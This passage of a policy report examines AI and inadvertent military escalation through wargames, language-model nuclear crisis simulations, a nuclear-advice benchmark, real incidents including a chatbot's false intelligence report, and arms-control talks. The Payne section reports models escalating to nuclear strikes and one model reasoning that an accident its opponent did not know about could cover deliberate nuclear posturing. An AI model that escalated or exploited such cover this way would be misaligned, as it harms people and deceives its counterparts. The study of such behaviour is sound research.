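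The players were on the side that caused the accidental escalation, and they knew the killings were a mistake. The researchers had scripted China's response, so the game could not test whether Beijing would believe an American explanation, a question on which Leys's scenarios depend.

### Not knowing what the enemy's AI can do

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State in a crisis with Purple State, another nuclear power, over a small ally of Green's. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple used AI in its military and government. The other group knew that Purple had such systems but not what they could do. The players did not know that the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round.

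Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't responded to the initial crisis in much the same way, mixing diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. They diverged in the last round, after Purple had struck Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons. Those who knew about the AI chose limited strikes in return, while the others chose a heavier conventional response, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. CSIS suggests that inadvertent escalation could take a new form, in which a government probes its rival to find out what the rival's systems can do.

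CSIS also concluded that its findings contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design does not support that conclusion, because Purple had AI in both versions, which differed in what the players knew. CSIS itself says future work should add a version with no AI. The finding about heavier strikes is also uncertain. It was the only significant difference among about six comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed their choices with others in the same room, so the study contains fewer than 29 independent judgements.

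Lin-Greenberg, Lamparth and CSIS all scripted the opponent so that they could compare how teams responded to the same events. But a scripted opponent cannot misread anything, so these experiments capture only one side of inadvertent escalation, however many players take part. RAND's game had people on both sides who could misunderstand each other, but nobody repeated it under different conditions. Running a two-sided game under different conditions would require far more experienced officials than most researchers can recruit.

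### Language models in command

Researchers can have language models play both sides of a crisis as many times as they like. The early results are now mostly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues gave their game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that the models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game in which a council guided by AI behaved more cautiously than a human one, yet China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI-guided council and backed down against the humans. Each council played only one game, but the result suggests that a cautious adviser does not always prevent a war.

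In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Their developers have since released stronger models. Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

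At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them.

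Most of this escalation was deliberate. The models selected nuclear strikes from a list and gave reasons for them, often that backing down would damage their credibility. But of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, only one was by choice, and that model was Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, once a final nuclear warning and once a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited", and a rule in the simulation replaced its choice with full-scale war.

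Payne included that rule to represent malfunctions and unauthorised actions. On any turn, there was a small chance that a model's action would be replaced by a more severe one, and only that model would know. Over many turns these chances added up, and 86% of games had at least one such accident. In this report's terms, the two wars were accidental escalation, but their number reflects Payne's rule and does not show how often real systems fail. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. Some treated an accident as an advantage, and Claude reasoned that one its opponent did not know about could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

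The games also contained misjudgements of the kind Posen feared. In one, Claude was close to winning with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A leader who presses an advantage because the enemy has shown restraint, and so provokes a desperate response, has escalated inadvertently. But the models had been told to win, and every game produced a winner, whereas a government that can accept a draw has less reason to take such risks.

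*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave 151 written scenarios to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Some of these also have stronger successors now. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and in those the model recommended one of five options to a named nuclear state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the wording and country and ran every prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

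The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games, and a single nuclear strike was enough for a game to count. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that retaliated, while the benchmark consists of single questions with no further turns.

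The benchmark can't produce unintended escalation, because the model chooses its answer and no opponent responds. The researchers also didn't collect answers from human experts, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the models are more aggressive than people would be. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether a model's advice is stable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an identical escalation prompt only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was also higher when the state seeking advice was North Korea (31%) than when it was the United States (10%), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

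Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had a person read the model's advice and decide what to do with it. A leader who asked a model only once could not know that it might give a different answer if asked again.

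## Incidents with automated systems, and the safeguards proposed

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous people familiar with it.

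*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard format, so the error reached readers in what looked like any other intelligence report. CNN found no single standard across the US military for checking what such tools produce.

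CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with the anonymous one. One source said the false report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding, and it might only have protested.

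The fault lay in a decision-support system and in how people used it, and no autonomous weapon took part. If the boarding had gone ahead, American commanders would have ordered it deliberately but because of a false report, the kind of case that RAND likens to accidental escalation. The officials caught the error because a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes preparation, which left time for someone to recheck the evidence before it began.

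### False alarms, mistaken shots and lost drones

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when its computers indicated an American missile launch and then four more. He had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov later spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut" and said he had been no more than half sure. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to respond, though they too might have waited for the radars.

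During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft after their systems misidentified them and nobody caught the errors in time. On 23 March an American battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for equipment to connect it properly to its headquarters. Ten days later another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

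Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16's instruments showed that a radar had locked on to it. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery. No one died. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to two automated systems triggering each other, although a person fired the missile.

The Patriot cases led to inquiries rather than a wider war because the victims were allies. The British government had no reason to suspect that the United States had meant to kill its airmen. An adversary would have had to decide whether to believe the American explanation, and the shootdowns provide no evidence of what it would have decided.

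In June 2019, Iranian forces shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, which flew under remote human supervision, near the Strait of Hormuz. The incident involved adversaries, but no one has shown that a machine failed. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States denied this. President Trump approved strikes on three sites and then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a crewed American patrol plane flying nearby. Both statements fit Lin-Greenberg's finding that the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation than the loss of a crew. But American officials had still prepared an attack, even though the drone carried no crew.

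Some 20 Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during an attack on Ukraine. NATO fighters shot down several of them, the first time the alliance's aircraft had engaged such a threat over its own territory. Governments disagreed about whether the incursion was an error. Moscow said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent the drones off course. Trump thought it could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted that it was not. Poland called for formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank. A stray drone can fly the same route and leave the same wreckage as one sent to test a neighbour's defences, so the allies had to judge Russia's purpose from other evidence.

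### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

None of the drones in these incidents is known to have chosen its own target, but two reports from Ukraine describe drones that did. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has described a test near Bakhmut in about 2024 in which drones attacked targets identified by AI, with no operator involved. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that ten drones were used and at least two soldiers died. The main evidence is Kokhanovskyy's own account.

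The evidence is better for a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators have wreckage. A small winged drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a building and exploded, killing three civilians. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in the wreckage, along with object-recognition software that was still readable because it was unencrypted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone had no link to an operator and that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first such deaths on record. There may have been other such attacks. The Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig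 KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the investigators examined wreckage from several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

On these accounts, the drones in both attacks were autonomous weapons, but the Zaporizhzhia drone was a borderline case. Its operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software only had to find the tanks. The deaths also had more to do with steering than with target selection, and a human pilot can likewise steer a drone into a wall.

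There is no sign that either attack widened the war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting at full scale since 2022 and already struck each other with drones and missiles almost every day, so neither government treated an attack by a drone without an operator as crossing a new threshold. The targets, soldiers and fuel tanks, were not autonomous systems that could fire back. Armed forces will evidently use such weapons in an existing war, but nothing in Ukraine has tested how a government would respond if one fired the first shot in a crisis.

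### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The 1983 false alarm, the drone lost in 2019, the drones over Poland and the incident with the Chinese ship were all dangerous moments between adversaries, but none led directly to war. Even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of war, all four would have ended peacefully about a fifth of the time, because (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.2. The real risk was probably much lower, but four cases are too few to establish that. If the chance was 5% each time, four peaceful endings were likely, but a government that had such an incident every year would still expect a war within about 20 years.

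The four cases are an even poorer guide to a flash war, since none involved autonomous systems on both sides. In each, a person made the decisive choice and had at least a few minutes to make it. Commanders who delegate more to machines would remove that human decision, which was the part of the process that worked. Perrow's theory of normal accidents also predicts long quiet periods between rare disasters, so a quiet period is only weak evidence against it.

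Secrecy makes the record harder to interpret. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, and the story of the Chinese ship came out because four people talked to reporters. There are probably other near misses known only within a few armed forces. If so, dangerous errors are more common than they appear, but a larger share of them ended harmlessly. Without a count of the hidden cases, outsiders cannot calculate either rate.

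### Human approval and testing

The most familiar safeguard is to require a person's approval for each attack. It addresses both the faulty sensor that picks out the wrong target and the drone that would apply a fixed rule at the wrong moment. But it works only if the person exercises some independent judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, can turn approval into a formality. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had a minute to decide, few other sources of information and, according to the British inquiry, training that taught them to trust the system.

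Chatbots may worsen overreliance on automated systems. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know they are wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper cited in the same article found that flattering chatbots make users overconfident. The article also quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to recognise rare exceptions. Petrov relied on much the same kind of intuition.

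Besides relying on intuition, however, Petrov asked whether the reported attack made sense and whether another sensor confirmed it. A military could require both checks. In the case of the Chinese ship, the approving officer would have had to see the original intelligence as well as the finished report. Officers usually have time for such checks when they assess intelligence or plan a boarding, but almost none when a missile is seconds away. Human approval therefore protects least in the fast, close encounters that worry theorists of a flash war.

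Testing addresses malfunctions and can begin long before a crisis. For instance, engineers could have tested the Patriot's classification rules against the flight paths of friendly aircraft. Rare faults are harder to find. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. A fault that appears once in a million encounters has about a 0.1% chance of showing up in a thousand trials. Testing also can't cover an adversary's secret software, and it does little to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon works as intended.

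### Rules for encounters

Confidence-building measures are steps such as notification, information-sharing and codes of conduct that help adversaries avoid a war neither wants. The usual model for measures covering autonomous craft is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their navies had spent years harassing each other. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer Walker twice in two days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, forbade simulated attacks, prescribed signals for announcing manoeuvres and set up annual meetings for the navies to review incidents. It needed no inspectors because it did not limit the number of ships or weapons, and captains could see whether the other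 side's ships were complying.

In 2021 CNAS proposed an agreement of this sort for autonomous systems. It could set minimum distances and specify how a craft should respond to a warning. It would help most with opposing systems that interact badly, because programmers on both sides could design for the same expected behaviour without sharing their code. A rule that every response must be milder than the provocation would be like keeping the product of the two factors in the book-pricing example below one.

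In 2024, CNAS discussed a related idea, marking uncrewed craft, along with rules of conduct for them. A light, a painted sign or a radio signal could show that a vessel had no crew, or that it was operating without remote control. A captain who received no answer from such a vessel would be less likely to interpret the silence as hostility. But if governments are more willing to attack machines than people, as RAND's game suggested, marking a vessel as uncrewed may make an attack more likely. Marks would also help an enemy sort its targets, so navies would probably remove them or switch them off in wartime. This is a smaller drawback because the marks are meant for the period before fighting starts.

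In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the most extreme form of delegation, in which a machine launches by itself. The statement is not binding, provides for no inspection, and does not cover software that warns or advises the people who decide. In 1983, Soviet computers falsely reported five missiles. A person was still in control, so the Soviet Union could have complied with such a commitment even during that false alarm.

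### Verification and compliance

Arms inspectors cannot count autonomous drones the way they count missile silos, because a drone's exterior does not show whether it needs permission to fire. Inspecting its code would expose military secrets, and the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones operate under jamming, without a link to their pilots, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. If an attack was a mistake, the government responsible might have no recording to prove it to its adversary.

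Rules about conduct avoid much of this difficulty, because the other side can see when an uncrewed boat comes too close, whatever software is on board. But the 1972 agreement worked partly because sailors on both ships could die in a collision, and the owner of an uncrewed boat has less to lose. Talks can also stop when they are most useful. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled its maritime safety talks with the American military, and the talks did not resume until 2024.

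The countries best able to build these weapons have opposed broader rules. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference open negotiations on a new protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft due that year.

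The conference met in Geneva that November and ended in the early hours of Saturday the 21st without such a mandate. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia could block formal negotiations all week, and delegates continued informally to get round its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the final decision commits members to "elaborate" an instrument and asks a group of government experts to report in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor excludes a legally binding instrument.

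A binding protocol that required human control could reduce accidents. But the convention restricts weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, not because they risk escalation. A drone that destroyed an early-warning radar on its operator's orders, and harmed no civilians, might comply with every rule under discussion in Geneva and still set off the escalation Posen described.
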